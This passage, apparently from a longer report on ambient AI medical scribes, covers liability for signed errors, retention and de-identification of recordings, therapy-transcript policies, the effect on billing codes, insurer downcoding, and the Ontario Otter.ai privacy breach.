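Correcting the error may take more than one edit. Fox's team found that 32% of the facts in their clean notes appeared in more than one place, so a doctor who fixes the allergy list may leave the false allergy in the assessment. The recording may be gone by the time anyone notices, since British guidance allows organisations to delete it after sign-off unless they need it to monitor safety. Without it, the patient may be the only person who can still say that the allergy isn't real.

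How often this happens is unknown, because none of these studies followed signed errors into later records.

### Who is liable for a signed error

In Britain, responsibility stays with the clinician who signs the note and the organisation that deploys the scribe. Fairweather writes that regulators, professional bodies and the organisations that defend doctors against claims agree on this. Half of the 141 British GPs who used scribes said they were slightly concerned about the legal risk. Courts in other countries may divide responsibility differently.

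This arrangement gives clinicians a reason to check the note and gives patients someone to hold responsible. But it also places the risk on clinicians, who often can't find an error without a transcript and may be unable to prove what was said once the recording is gone. An attestation could increase that risk by documenting the doctor's claim to have reviewed the note. This would help a patient's lawyer even if the doctor had read every word and the mistake was a missing sentence.

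## Who keeps the recordings, and what may vendors do with them?

Vendors usually delete the audio and transcript of a visit, but in the US they may be able to keep a de-identified copy indefinitely, with names, dates and other identifiers removed. A patient told that the hospital deletes recordings within 30 days may not realise this.

### How long the recordings last

Each hospital and vendor sets its own retention period, and the table below gives some examples. The figures for UCLA Health and Microsoft come from the New York Times article that the Oman Observer reprinted, and Abridge's comes from the Hawaii study. UCSF Health tells patients how long it keeps recordings, as does UChicago Medicine in *AI in the exam room*. The table also includes two therapy scribes, using SimplePractice's *Transcript retention FAQs* for its own product and Michigan Public (2026) for Berries. The entry for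 Nabla is the least reliable because it comes from a competitor's blog, Commure's *Best AI Scribe for Family Medicine (2026)*.

| Vendor or hospital | What it keeps, and for how long |
|---|---|
| Microsoft (Dragon Copilot) | Audio and transcript for up to 90 days |
| Abridge | Audio and transcript for 30 days |
| UCSF Health | Recordings for up to 30 days |
| UCLA Health | Audio and transcript for 14 days |
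| Nabla | No audio after processing; notes for 14 days unless the customer changes the setting |
| UChicago Medicine | Recordings for up to a week, often less than a day |
| SimplePractice (Note Taker) | No audio after transcription; transcript until the therapist signs the note, or for 7 days at most |
| Berries | No audio after processing; transcripts on servers in the US |

A short retention period leaves less for a hacker to steal, but it gives clinicians less time to check the note. SimplePractice deletes the transcript and the draft if a therapist hasn't signed the note after seven days, and the therapist then has to write the note by hand.

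UCSF Health refuses patients who request a copy because it doesn't consider the recording part of the official medical record. It also generally doesn't let patients make their own recordings.

### How US law lets a vendor keep a copy

The business associate agreement between a hospital and a vendor sets out what the vendor may do with data that identifies patients. The *Model Business Associate Agreement*, a sample contract from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lets the vendor use patient data as reasonably necessary to provide its service.

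Training an AI model on that data is harder to justify. The law firm Foley & Lardner explains in *HIPAA Compliance Risks with AI Scribes in Health Care* that HIPAA generally requires a patient's authorization for anything beyond treatment, payment and the provider's health care operations. A vendor that trains on identifiable recordings without authorization needs a strong argument that the training counts as one of the provider's operations. A lawsuit over recordings from a children's hospital alleges that a vendor used them to improve its product.

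HIPAA doesn't apply to data that a company has properly de-identified, as Gerke and Simon point out. It allows two methods of de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, the company removes 18 listed kinds of identifier. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes that the risk of identifying anyone is very small.

The vendor needs a contract with the hospital to de-identify the data, since it has to start with identifiable data. After that, the main limits on its use of the data are the contract and its own promises. Foley & Lardner warns that vendors often say their data is de-identified without strictly following either de-identification method. It advises hospitals to ask which method the vendor used and for evidence that someone analysed the risk of re-identification.

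Hospitals can also refuse any secondary use, meaning any use other than writing the patient's note. UCSF Health tells patients that it doesn't use recordings for research or training, and UChicago Medicine rules out all secondary use. Michael Turken, a physician at UCSF Health, told the New York Times that other contracts may allow the vendor to train AI on anonymised data. Patients rarely see these contracts, so they have to rely on what the hospital tells them.

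### What Abridge's contracts allow

Abridge publishes several of its standard contracts. Its *Business Associate Agreement* allows the company to de-identify patient data and sets no limit on what it may then do with the de-identified data.

The agreement also has unusual terms for when a customer leaves. It requires Abridge to return or destroy the patient data it doesn't need for its administration or legal duties. But in a later clause both sides accept that this will not be feasible "except in certain limited circumstances", and that Abridge will keep the data under the terms of its consumer apps. That makes some sense for a patient who has saved a visit in Abridge's patient app, but for everyone else it is hard to reconcile with deletion after 30 days. The agreement's privacy protections still cover whatever Abridge keeps, and a large hospital may have negotiated different terms.

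A hospital also has to read more than its privacy contract, the business associate agreement. In Abridge's *Master Services Agreement (MSA)* for US government customers, the data rights provisions override that agreement wherever the two conflict. However, Abridge promises in the MSA to take all steps that HIPAA requires, and other commercially reasonable ones, to prevent anyone from re-identifying the data.

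Clinicians who sign up on their own accept broader terms, giving Abridge a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use content they upload for any purpose consistent with its privacy policy and with laws such as HIPAA. They are also solely responsible for getting the patient's consent. Under the terms of its separate patient app, Abridge owns the de-identified data it derives from patients' recordings and may use it for any lawful business purpose.

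Abridge's public privacy policy doesn't give hospital patients the answer, because it excludes data from hospital customers and refers patients to their provider. None of these terms is evidence that Abridge has trained a model on a particular hospital's visits, but they show how much a patient's privacy depends on documents the patient didn't sign.

### What Safe Harbor leaves in a transcript

The 18 identifiers include names, phone numbers, email addresses, places smaller than a state, dates more specific than a year, ages over 89 and voiceprints. According to *How SimplePractice protects your privacy through de-identification* (2026), the list also covers a patient's relatives, employers and household members.

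The company's own example is an easy one. It removes a client's name, address, phone number and email address from a few sentences about anxiety, and what remains could describe thousands of people. Therapy clients also tell stories, though, and a story can identify someone without any of those details. Here is an invented example:

> I'm 47, and I haven't been able to drive past the quarry in Millbrook since Tom's accident in March 2024. I was the only woman on the rescue team, and I was the one who found him. My brother is the mayor, so everyone knows.

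Removing the names, the town and the month leaves this:

> I'm 47, and I haven't been able to drive past the quarry in PLACE since NAME's accident in 2024. I was the only woman on the rescue team, and I was the one who found him. My brother is the mayor, so everyone knows.

Anyone from the town would recognise the speaker. A stranger might identify her from only a news report about a fatal quarry accident and a list of local mayors. Her age, her role and her brother's job can all stay, because none of them is on the list of identifiers that must be removed.

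The last of the 18 categories is a catch-all for any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code. It arguably covers "the only woman on the rescue team", but software can find a phone number far more easily than it can tell that a detail is unique. HIPAA also doesn't treat data as de-identified if the company actually knows that the remaining information could identify someone. But if only software has processed the transcript, perhaps nobody at the company has that knowledge.

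SimplePractice acknowledges that life events and specific disclosures in a transcript might identify someone, and says it also removes "unique stories". Removing them makes clients harder to recognise, but it also makes the transcript less useful, because the story is often what the session is about. The company runs transcripts through three machine-learning tools, but doesn't report how many identifiers they miss.

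Gerke and Simon write that combining de-identified data with other datasets makes it relatively easy to re-identify people, and therapists' groups make the same point, but none of them has tested this on scribe transcripts. Clearly, some transcripts would identify the speaker, but we don't know whether that is one in ten or one in ten thousand.

Audio is harder to de-identify than text because a voice can identify the patient. Gerke and Simon suggest that a company may need to alter the voice with software, or destroy the recording and keep only a de-identified transcript. If the company destroys the recording before anyone checks the transcript, a doctor looking for mistakes may have only memory to rely on.

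### SimplePractice keeps therapy transcripts

In September 2025, Jacobin's *Your Therapist's Notes Could Become Fodder For AI* reported that some companies selling note-taking software to therapists had terms that allowed them to sell therapy records and use them to train other AI. Berries, by contrast, says it doesn't train its models on therapy sessions.

SimplePractice, which says 250,000 therapists use its services, sells a scribe called Note Taker along with software for billing, scheduling and record-keeping. In its June 2025 terms, the company promised that until it had built a way to opt out, it wouldn't keep transcripts beyond the period when therapists could use them.

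On 17 June 2026, SimplePractice began to retain de-identified Note Taker transcripts, with a setting that lets therapists opt in or out. It opted existing users out by default, but it opts in anyone who enables Note Taker from that date on. Therapists can change the setting for all their clients, for one client or for a single session. The owner of a group practice can't change it for the practice's therapists.

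For therapists who are opted in, the process starts when they sign the note or after seven days, whichever comes first. Software replaces the identifiers with placeholders. The company then stores the text apart from any record of the client, therapist or appointment, a step it calls "de-coupling", and mixes it with other transcripts. A few authorised staff can read the pooled transcripts, and the company logs their access.

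SimplePractice says that after de-coupling, nobody can find a particular person's transcript in the pool, so it can't delete one for a client who changes their mind or produce one in response to a subpoena. De-coupling does make a transcript harder to trace to a client, but the claim may be too strong, since staff who can read the transcripts could presumably search them for a distinctive event such as the quarry accident.

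SimplePractice's staff use the transcripts to evaluate Note Taker's drafts and rewrite the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives. For example, if Note Taker treated any mention of "pain" as a bad sign, staff could add that talking about pain can be progress for a client. The company says it isn't building an AI therapist or training an AI model. Training would change the model itself, which comes from Anthropic and runs on Amazon's cloud service.

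A model can sometimes reproduce text it was trained on, while a prompt contains only what its writers put there. But rewriting prompts can still involve people reading what clients said in therapy, so a client who doesn't want strangers to read it would have reason to object.

The promise not to train is also weaker than a contract term. The June 2025 terms required SimplePractice to stop outside suppliers from training their models on customers' data, but did not bar SimplePractice from doing so itself. They also let the company change them by updating the web page. SimplePractice may have revised them since.

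### What therapists object to

The Psychotherapy Action Network, an advocacy group for therapists, warned that de-identified data can still identify people and that companies are likely to see clients' disclosures as a way to make money (ClearHealthCosts, 2026). It also questioned whether clients understand how their words might help develop commercial products.

Some clinicians fear that companies will use records of their work to build AI therapists. ClearHealthCosts pointed to Ash, a mental health chatbot whose maker advertises that it trained the system on "proprietary expert data". The report doesn't connect that data to SimplePractice. SimplePractice says it doesn't sell transcripts, share them with third parties, or use them to build anything that delivers therapy or makes clinical decisions.

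That last boundary may be hard to maintain. SimplePractice says retained transcripts will improve Note Taker and "other AI-powered features", and it listed a tool that helps therapists write treatment plans in a press release on the day the policy began. The company says the clinician remains in control of care decisions, but a tool that drafts a treatment plan is closer to clinical advice than one that writes up a session.

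ClearHealthCosts also asked whether the policy complied with HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard, which limits the use of patient data to what a task requires. SimplePractice replied that it doesn't use protected health information to improve Note Taker, because it de-identifies the transcripts first. That is a good legal answer, except for any client whose transcript still identifies them.

The strongest objection is to opting new users in by default. SimplePractice says it opted existing users out to avoid changing what they had signed up for, which suggests it expected some of them to object. New users see a notice during setup, but many people accept defaults without thinking about them. The share of users who are opted in will probably grow as new therapists join.

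The client has no setting to change. SimplePractice offers therapists a sample consent form and a guide to share with clients, but therapists must check with a lawyer or licensing board whether their own forms need updating. A client whose therapist doesn't mention the policy may never learn about it, or may learn only after the transcript is in the pool.

### Should hospitals delete the transcripts?

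Many hospitals delete transcripts that researchers would like to keep. In a December 2025 article in the New England Journal of Medicine, Goodman and Morgan argued that hospitals should keep them. The prostate cancer patient group IPCSG summarised the article in *AI Medical Scribes*. Goodman and Morgan believe that most US hospitals, and perhaps all, delete transcripts once the clinician has finished the note. They based this estimate on conversations with colleagues and discussions in professional networks, since hospitals haven't published their policies.

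According to the summary, hospitals delete transcripts mainly because they fear malpractice suits, in which lawyers can demand any transcript that still exists. Hospitals keep each transcript long enough for the doctor to edit the note, then delete it before a patient would typically sue. Huang and colleagues also warn that people reviewing complaints could request these files.

A transcript that contradicts the signed note could be especially damaging. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes "hallucinated compliance", where the AI fills in a standard section of the note with something that never happened. The transcript could be the only evidence that a documented examination didn't take place, so a hospital's lawyers have good reason to want it deleted, though the patient has just as good a reason to want it kept.

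There are arguments for deletion besides avoiding blame. The patient agreed to a recording so that the doctor could write a note, and every extra copy could leak. Keeping transcripts may also create legal duties. *All about AI scribes*, a guide from the law firm McDermott, tells providers that keep transcripts to check whether state law treats them as medical records, which could require the hospital to store them for a set time. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Flynn, a lawyer who advises health systems, suggests asking whether an AI output materially informed or documented a clinical decision, and warns that keeping too much also creates legal exposure. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a review of official guidance, reports that NHS Scotland expects automatic deletion unless there is a legal or operational reason to keep the data.

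Goodman and Morgan's first argument for keeping transcripts is accuracy. They describe a hypothetical patient whose back pain feels like fire across one side, hurts to touch and doesn't get worse with movement. The AI's note records "musculoskeletal back pain" and a plan for physical therapy. The patient's own words could have pointed to shingles without a rash, but the note doesn't include them.

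They also see research uses for transcripts, which could show whether doctors who interrupt more make more diagnostic errors, or whether patients with rare cancers mention subtle symptoms years before diagnosis. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* adds that a verbatim account makes it harder for clinicians to ignore or play down what a patient said, but that this benefit has to be weighed against privacy and security. Vendors that keep de-identified transcripts can use them to build products, while the hospital that treated the patients may have no transcripts left to study.

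Hospitals don't need to keep everything to check accuracy. The August 2026 census and the UC Davis pilot each examined only a few hundred drafts. A hospital could audit a few hundred randomly chosen visits in the weeks before it deletes the transcripts, and keep only the results. Goodman and Morgan note that the law may shield transcripts from lawsuits if a hospital uses them only for quality improvement.

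Contracts can restrict publication of the results. Abridge's terms for individual clinicians forbid them to publish test results or comparisons without the company's written consent. Its government contract bans customers from disclosing evaluations, but allows studies for publication if the customer tells Abridge when the study starts and sends it a draft at least five days before submission.

To study rare cancers, researchers would have to follow the same patients for years. Goodman and Morgan suggest permanently de-identifying transcripts, among other options, but then nobody could connect an early remark to a later diagnosis. They acknowledge that transcripts linked to patients carry the most risk as well as the most value, and suggest new laws to protect these transcripts, such as a period during which lawyers couldn't demand them for malpractice cases. Such a law would reduce the hospital's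 legal risk, but it would also keep the transcript from a patient who needed it to prove that the note was wrong.

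## What have scribes been given to do beyond writing notes?

Vendors now sell scribes that suggest billing codes, draft referrals, prepare clinicians for visits and help get insurers to approve treatment. Most of these functions leave the decision to a clinician, and some need information beyond the conversation. The most evidence is on billing. Doctors bill for more after they get a scribe, but the data can't show how much of the increase comes from work they used to do without recording it.

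Vendors have a commercial reason to add functions. In 2025 Doximity began offering US clinicians a free scribe. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, argue that basic transcription is becoming a commodity, so vendors have to compete on what their products do after the transcript. When Ambience Healthcare announced new funding in July 2025, it advertised that its scribe "drives revenue-cycle performance", meaning it helps hospitals get paid. The Peterson Health Technology Institute had reported in March 2025 that vendors were expanding into nursing, billing, visit preparation, referrals and orders.

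### Which functions go beyond drafting?

| Function | Example | Information needed besides the conversation | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and referrals | Scribes in English hospitals and GP surgeries | None | Drafts the text |
| Visit preparation | On vendors' lists by March 2025 | The patient's existing chart | Gathers what the clinician needs beforehand |
| Billing codes | Ambience, July 2025 | Sometimes notes, test results and the list of known problems | Suggests codes for the bill |
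| Insurance approval | Abridge and Highmark Health, August 2025 | The insurer's rules and the patient's coverage | Aims to get a decision during the visit |
| Voice analysis | Canary Speech's app for Dragon Copilot, October 2025 | None, but it analyses the sound as well as the words | Gives the clinician a summary of the patient's mental state |
| Orders | Epic's AI Charting, February 2026 | None | Suggests orders to the clinician |

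Letters are the smallest step beyond notes, because they reuse what the scribe has already heard. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, an evaluation in England, notes that a scribe connected to the EHR can also fill in parts of the record.

Reading the chart is a bigger change. A scribe that only listens works from what people said in one visit, while a coding tool may combine that with years of test results and earlier diagnoses. Hospitals had software that prompted doctors to add diagnoses long before AI scribes. Dai and colleagues cite Epic's pop-up reminders as an example, which hospitals have used to get more conditions on record. The conversation now gives such software much more information to use.

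### Insurance approval during the visit

US insurers require doctors to get approval before some treatments, a process called prior authorization. Insurers initially refuse about one request in ten, and most requests still involve phone calls, faxes or other manual work, according to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop with hospitals, insurers, vendors and federal agencies.

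In August 2025 Abridge and Highmark Health, which owns both an insurer and hospitals, announced that they would work on software for insurance approvals that would compare the conversation with the insurer's policy while the patient is still in the room. In a hypothetical example from the Peterson report, a doctor requests 18 sessions of physical therapy, and the software warns that the usual standard is 12, that the insurer could approve 12 immediately, and that more would need further evidence.

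This could save a patient days of waiting. It could also lead a doctor to ask for 12 sessions because that is easier, even if the patient needs 18. If the software prompts the doctor to collect missing details, it changes the conversation it is recording. A question asked for the insurer's benefit may sound like an ordinary medical question to the patient.

The evidence for faster approvals is thin. Optum Rx, which manages drug benefits, reported that a pilot with Cleveland Clinic cut appeals by 88% and refusals due to missing information by 68%. Those are the company's own figures for a prescription approval tool, so they don't show what a scribe would add. Insurers also differ widely in what they require approval for. Four major US insurers together require it for more than 5,000 procedure codes, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes.

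Automation may also create more work. Some workshop participants described "bot wars", in which software on both sides increases the number of messages about each request. One provider complained, "Bots don't get tired of asking questions". The Peterson institute found no evidence yet that AI had lowered the overall cost of approvals.

### How much more do doctors bill?

US doctors bill most office visits at one of several levels, with level 5 the highest for a patient they already know. The level depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how long the visit took, and the doctor's documentation has to support it. A scribe that records more of the visit can therefore justify a higher bill even if the doctor does the same work.

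*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) compared 698 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't. It measured billing in relative value units (RVUs), which reflect the time, skill and intensity of a service and which Medicare converts to dollars. Adopters billed 1.81 more RVUs a week than non-adopters (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 2.75), worth $3,044 a year at Medicare rates.

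Adopters also had 0.80 more visits a week. According to UCSF's own summary, RVUs rose 5.8% and visits 2.8%, so roughly half the gain in RVUs came from seeing more patients and the rest from billing more per visit. This split is rough because the estimate for visits was imprecise. Physicians chose for themselves whether to use a scribe. Holmgren and colleagues also could not tell whether the higher billing came from more services, more accurate coding or inflated coding.

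Insurers did not reject a larger share of the adopters' claims. That is only mildly reassuring, because an insurer can accept a claim that was coded too high. The data also end in April 2025, before several large insurers began cutting payments for high-level visits.

Vendors advertise much larger financial gains than independent researchers have found. The Peterson report cites a health system where Suki's scribe brought in $1,004 more per clinician a month, according to a KLAS report that Suki distributes. Level 4 visits by established patients rose by 7% and level 5 visits by 5%. Fierce Healthcare's *Early evaluation of AI scribes finds decreased burnout but limited financial ROI* reports that Suki has claimed $54,000 a year per user from seeing more patients, and that some health systems saw no change in billing.

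| Source of the estimate | Extra revenue per clinician a year | Comparison with clinicians who had no scribe? |
|---|---|---|
| Study of five academic centres | About $2,000 | Yes |
| UCSF study | $3,044 | Yes |
| KLAS report on Suki | About $12,000 | None reported |
| Suki's own claim | $54,000 | None reported |

The first two estimates are more credible because they allow for changes that affected every doctor, but they aren't independent because UCSF was one of the five centres. None of the four figures is net of the scribe's price.

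Scribes can also increase the number of recorded diagnoses. Dai and colleagues cite a Texas Oncology study in which diagnoses per visit rose from 3.0 to 4.1. Riverside Health, a Virginia hospital system that uses Abridge, reported 14% more diagnoses that affect payment in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. The US government pays Medicare Advantage insurers more for sicker members, so the extra diagnoses can raise an insurer's income as well as a hospital's.

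The effect may not hold for every illness. In the Massachusetts study of annual check-ups, clinicians entered a depression code less often with an ambient scribe than without one. A scribe may also suggest a diagnosis that the clinician leaves off the bill.

### Fuller notes or inflated codes?

Suppose a patient comes in with a sore knee, and the doctor also spends two minutes changing her blood pressure medicine. A hurried doctor might write up only the knee and bill at level 3. With a scribe, the note includes both problems, and the doctor accurately bills at level 4.

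Suppose instead that the patient only mentions that she takes blood pressure tablets, and the scribe's note lists her blood pressure as a problem the doctor managed that day. The doctor signs the note and again bills at level 4, this time for work nobody did. This mistake is plausible, since a scribe in the Toronto study turned a passing mention of heartburn into the main diagnosis. Both level 4 visits could produce the same insurance claim, so claims data alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

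Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of scribes. It examined six health systems that had announced they were using ambient scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits by established patients billed at level 4 or 5 rose by 7 to 12 percentage points at each system.

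The study had no comparison group of systems without scribes, and much of the period came before scribes were common. The billing rules also changed in 2021 to base a visit's level less on the documented history and examination and more on medical decisions or time. Trilliant Health's earlier analysis found a similar rise across US physician offices, with the share of established-patient visits billed at level 4 going from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023. Trilliant Health concludes that fraud is unlikely because it would require conspiracy, but a careless clinician and a scribe that overstates problems could inflate bills unintentionally.

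Insurers have argued that coding in hospital care is inflated. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed claims for Blue Cross Blue Shield, a federation of US insurers. They looked closely at anaemia after childbirth, a diagnosis that raises the payment for a maternity stay. At hospitals where the diagnosis grew fastest, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 4.0% in spring 2022 to 12.3% in early 2025. Blood transfusions rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%.

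Some of that rise could be a correction. The share at the other hospitals was already 7.9% in 2022 and reached 8.2% in 2025, so the fast-growing group may have been missing real cases at first. Catching up to the others would account for about half the increase, but the group then went well past them. Transfusions are also an imperfect check, because doctors can treat milder anaemia with iron.

A chart audit provides stronger evidence of inflation. At one hospital system, the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions. An insurer and its obstetrician audited cases there and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria. This was one extreme case, and the insurer had a financial interest in the result.

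Neither finding shows that an ambient scribe was responsible. The claims analysis links the increase to AI only by timing. Blood tests reveal anaemia, so if AI played a part, software that scans laboratory results is more likely to be the cause than software that listens to conversations. Wennberg and colleagues describe both kinds, and hospitals may use them together. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, objected that the study confuses better documentation with aggressive coding.

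In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association put the added cost of AI billing tools at about $942 million over two years, without a matching rise in treatment (LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Vendors replied that their tools correct years of incomplete documentation. The American Hospital Association adds in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that hospitals have sicker patients, with a standard measure of severity up about 5% between 2019 and 2024, and that insurers have faced their own allegations of inflating diagnoses in Medicare Advantage.

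Hospitals and insurers both have money at stake, so the few points on which they agree are more useful. According to Axios, both groups agreed at an off-the-record Peterson workshop that coding intensity had risen. Agreeing that bills went up doesn't settle whether they were too high. In July 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that reports to Congress, called the effect on spending uncertain and said the tools' accuracy may be hard to verify (GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026)). Researchers at the University of Minnesota School of Public Health are leading a nationwide study of scribes that may help.

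The best test would be to compare the recording with the signed note and the bill. Trilliant Health argues that scribes make this possible because they create a digital record of every visit. But hospitals and vendors often delete that record within weeks, so an insurer that questions a bill months later may have only the note. Dai and colleagues suggest randomly checking signed notes against the audio, which a hospital could do before the audio is deleted. They also want hospitals to turn off any setting that automatically accepts a scribe's diagnoses.

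The Peterson report emphasises that even perfectly accurate coding would raise costs under current rules. A patient who pays a percentage of each bill would pay more for the same visit. Most workshop participants therefore supported adjusting prices. That would be fairer than treating every higher bill as fraud, but it would hurt doctors whose notes and bills haven't changed.

### How insurers responded

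Some insurers have responded by downcoding, or paying for a lower level of visit than the doctor billed. Cigna planned to start doing this on 1 October 2025 to physicians who, in its view, consistently billed high levels for visits that didn't appear to need them (Cantrell, 2025, *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*). It would judge this from the main diagnosis and other details in the claim. According to the Advisory Board (2026), a healthcare research firm, paying one level lower costs the provider about $50 a visit on average.

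Aetna introduced a similar policy on the same date, and the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) counted 11 other insurers with active or proposed programmes (AASM's *Growing trend of downcoding among commercial payers*). Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts expected its review to affect 1–2% of primary care physicians and 3–4% of specialists, and lets those physicians appeal by sending more documentation (Becker's *Payer reimbursement policies making headlines*).

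Automatic downcoding has the same weakness as the studies of claims, because it doesn't use the full record of a visit. A doctor who deals with four problems in a visit for a minor complaint could be underpaid despite billing accurately. The doctor can appeal, but that takes time the scribe was meant to save.

Cigna paused its downcoding policy in California after the state's medical association questioned its legality. Maryland fined the company $80,000 and told it to stop automatic downcoding, according to AASM's *States challenge private insurer E/M downcoding*. Indiana's 2026 legislation requires insurers to notify providers of downcoded claims and bars insurers from downcoding based on AI alone.

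Doctors without scribes could lose most from this dispute. If insurers cut rates for everyone because notes have become fuller, a small practice that still types its own notes would be paid less without having benefited from fuller ones. According to the Peterson report, hospitals without AI tools are more likely to be small, rural and independent.

### Wards and patients' rooms

Most evidence on scribes comes from clinics, but vendors also sell them for hospital wards, as Microsoft does with its nursing version of Dragon Copilot. Nurses do many short tasks, so a useful scribe may need to record several times a shift and capture observations that nurses normally enter without speaking.

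In *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation*, Bracken, Whelehan and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten junior doctors in Ireland who had used Heidi's scribe on simulated orthopaedic ward rounds. The doctors liked having notes available immediately, and one was surprised that a loud pager did not show up in the note. They also found mistakes, such as "axial dressing" for Aquacel, a wound dressing. They expected problems with slow Wi-Fi, isolation rooms and paper charts.

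Two of their ideas would change who relies on the recording. One doctor suggested that a single intern could check and print all the notes while the others did urgent jobs. If that intern had missed part of the round, they couldn't check the notes from that part against their own memory of the conversation, which is the review's main safeguard. Another doctor liked the idea that doctors who missed a round could log in and see exactly what people had said. That would help with handovers but give more staff access to the patient's words.

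Some hospitals also fit rooms with cameras so that staff elsewhere can watch patients who might fall, or with video links for remote nurses. A system that detects falls has to watch for hours, while a clinic scribe runs only during a visit, so it could also capture visitors, washing, sleep and private phone calls. It needs to know the position of the patient's body but has no obvious need for speech. A hospital could leave the microphone off, or process the video in the room and send out only an alert. If it later used the same equipment to write notes automatically, the safety camera would also record everything said at the bedside.

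Fall detection and automatic notes therefore need separate evaluations, one that compares the number of falls before and after installation and one that checks the notes for accuracy. Both would need a comparison ward, because hospitals often change staffing when they install new equipment.

### Who approves a new function?

A hospital usually decides which scribe functions to buy, and a clinician accepts or rejects each suggestion. Neither step necessarily involves reassessing the whole system. *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of Cleveland Clinic's rollout, notes that few health systems have described how they deploy a scribe across the organisation. Health systems also lack a standard way to oversee these tools once they are in use, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Sharp HealthCare, MaineHealth, other large systems share ROI impact from Abridge*.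 Researchers at Duke University have proposed the SCRIBE framework, which combines human review with automated checks.

A committee that approved a scribe for writing notes would have asked about privacy and accuracy. A billing function raises other questions, such as whether the software suggests too many codes and whether the vendor's sales pitch depends on higher revenue. Dai and colleagues advise hospitals to judge scribes on clinical and operational results, not on how much they raise billing levels, though that may be hard when the extra revenue pays for the scribe.

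Clinicians can reject a code or an order, but they may not control what the software reads to produce it. An approval tool may also share patient details with an insurer, and a voice analysis app sends audio to a second company. The patient may have no setting to change, as with SimplePractice's new retention default for therapy transcripts.

Clinicians at Pennsylvania asked patients at every visit for permission to record, but a patient can agree without knowing that the software has gained new functions since the last appointment. Even the disclosure that Dai and colleagues recommend wouldn't tell them. It explains why an AI tool is recording the visit and assures patients that the clinician has the final say over the note, but it doesn't mention billing codes or insurance approvals.

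Hospitals need to ask patients again when the conversation will be used for a new purpose or shared with a new recipient, but not every time a vendor improves the layout of a note. A patient who is happy for a doctor to have a better note may not want an insurer's software to use the conversation. The clinician could add one sentence to the usual request, such as "It also suggests billing codes from what we say", and let the patient refuse that function while still accepting the note. That would work only if the vendor lets the clinician turn the function off for a single visit.

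## How could the recordings leak or be used against patients and clinicians?

Hackers have stolen recordings of patients' conversations, software has sent them to the wrong people, and an employer has used a former employee's therapy transcript against her in court. None of these confirmed cases involved an ambient scribe, but the tools held similar data, so the cases are a fair guide to what could happen to a scribe's recordings.

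| Kind of risk | Example | Has it happened? |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A meeting tool recorded Ontario doctors discussing patients and emailed the results, 2024 | Yes |
| Accident | A British GP app showed users other patients' consultations, 2020 | Yes |
| Attack | A hacker stole recorded patient calls from a US care-coordination company, 2025 | Yes |
| Attack | A hacker steals recordings from a scribe vendor | Possible, with no publicly confirmed case known |
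| Authorised use | An employer obtained a woman's typed therapy sessions for a lawsuit | Yes |
| Authorised use | Lawyers or police obtain a scribe's recording | Possible |
| Authorised use | A scribe vendor uses a hospital's recordings to improve its product | Alleged in a lawsuit |
| Authorised use | An employer uses AI to rate nurses' empathy on patient calls, 2024 | Yes, according to nurses |

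### The Ontario hospital recording

In September 2024, Otter.ai, a tool that transcribes and summarises online meetings, recorded doctors at an Ontario hospital as they discussed seven patients. The hospital had never approved the tool. Scassa explains in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that Otter.ai can scan a user's calendar, join the meetings it finds and share the transcript with the other participants without the user doing anything more.

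The fullest account is the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025), a letter to the hospital. The Otter.ai account belonged to a physician who had left the hospital in June 2023. He had used his personal email address for the hospital's meeting group, against hospital policy. The organiser of the liver specialists' meetings didn't remove him from the invitation when he left, so the link stayed in his personal calendar for more than a year.

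In September 2024 he installed Otter.ai on his own device. On 23 September the tool used the link in his calendar to join the online meeting and recorded it without notice. The doctors found out when the tool emailed them a summary and access to the transcript, which included patients' names, diagnoses and treatment.

The hospital cancelled the tool's invitation and told everyone on the recipient list to delete the email. Of the 65 people on the list, 53 confirmed that they had deleted it or never received it. The other 12 appeared to have left the hospital. The former physician confirmed that he had removed hospital material from his own accounts, but he didn't respond when the hospital told him to ask Otter.ai to delete the recording.

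The commissioner's office said the hospital should have asked Otter.ai directly. Thirteen months after the meeting, the hospital still had no confirmation that the company had deleted anything. Two of the seven patients had died, and the hospital did not write to the other five until 17 December 2024, almost three months after the meeting.

Some of the hospital's fixes, such as setting its firewall to block Otter.ai and similar tools on site, would not have prevented this breach, because the tool belonged to someone who no longer worked there and joined through an ordinary meeting link. Two of the commissioner's recommendations address the cause more directly. One is to check that departing staff lose access to everything, including calendar invitations. The other is to require the host of any online meeting about patients to admit each participant by hand.

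This breach was small, and it is more relevant to clinicians who install their own transcription apps, because a scribe that a clinician switches on for each visit wouldn't join a meeting by itself. The hospital had no contract with the company that it could use to demand deletion, and the physician's privacy training in 2021 and 2022 had not covered AI tools. In January 2026 the commissioner published guidance on scribes for the whole health sector, according to DWW's *New guidance released on use of AI scribes by health information custodians*.

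### How Ontario checked vendors' security

Ontario's list of approved scribes, which took effect in April 2025 after the breach, was supposed to give doctors safer choices. But the province had approved many of the vendors without seeing independent evidence that they were secure.

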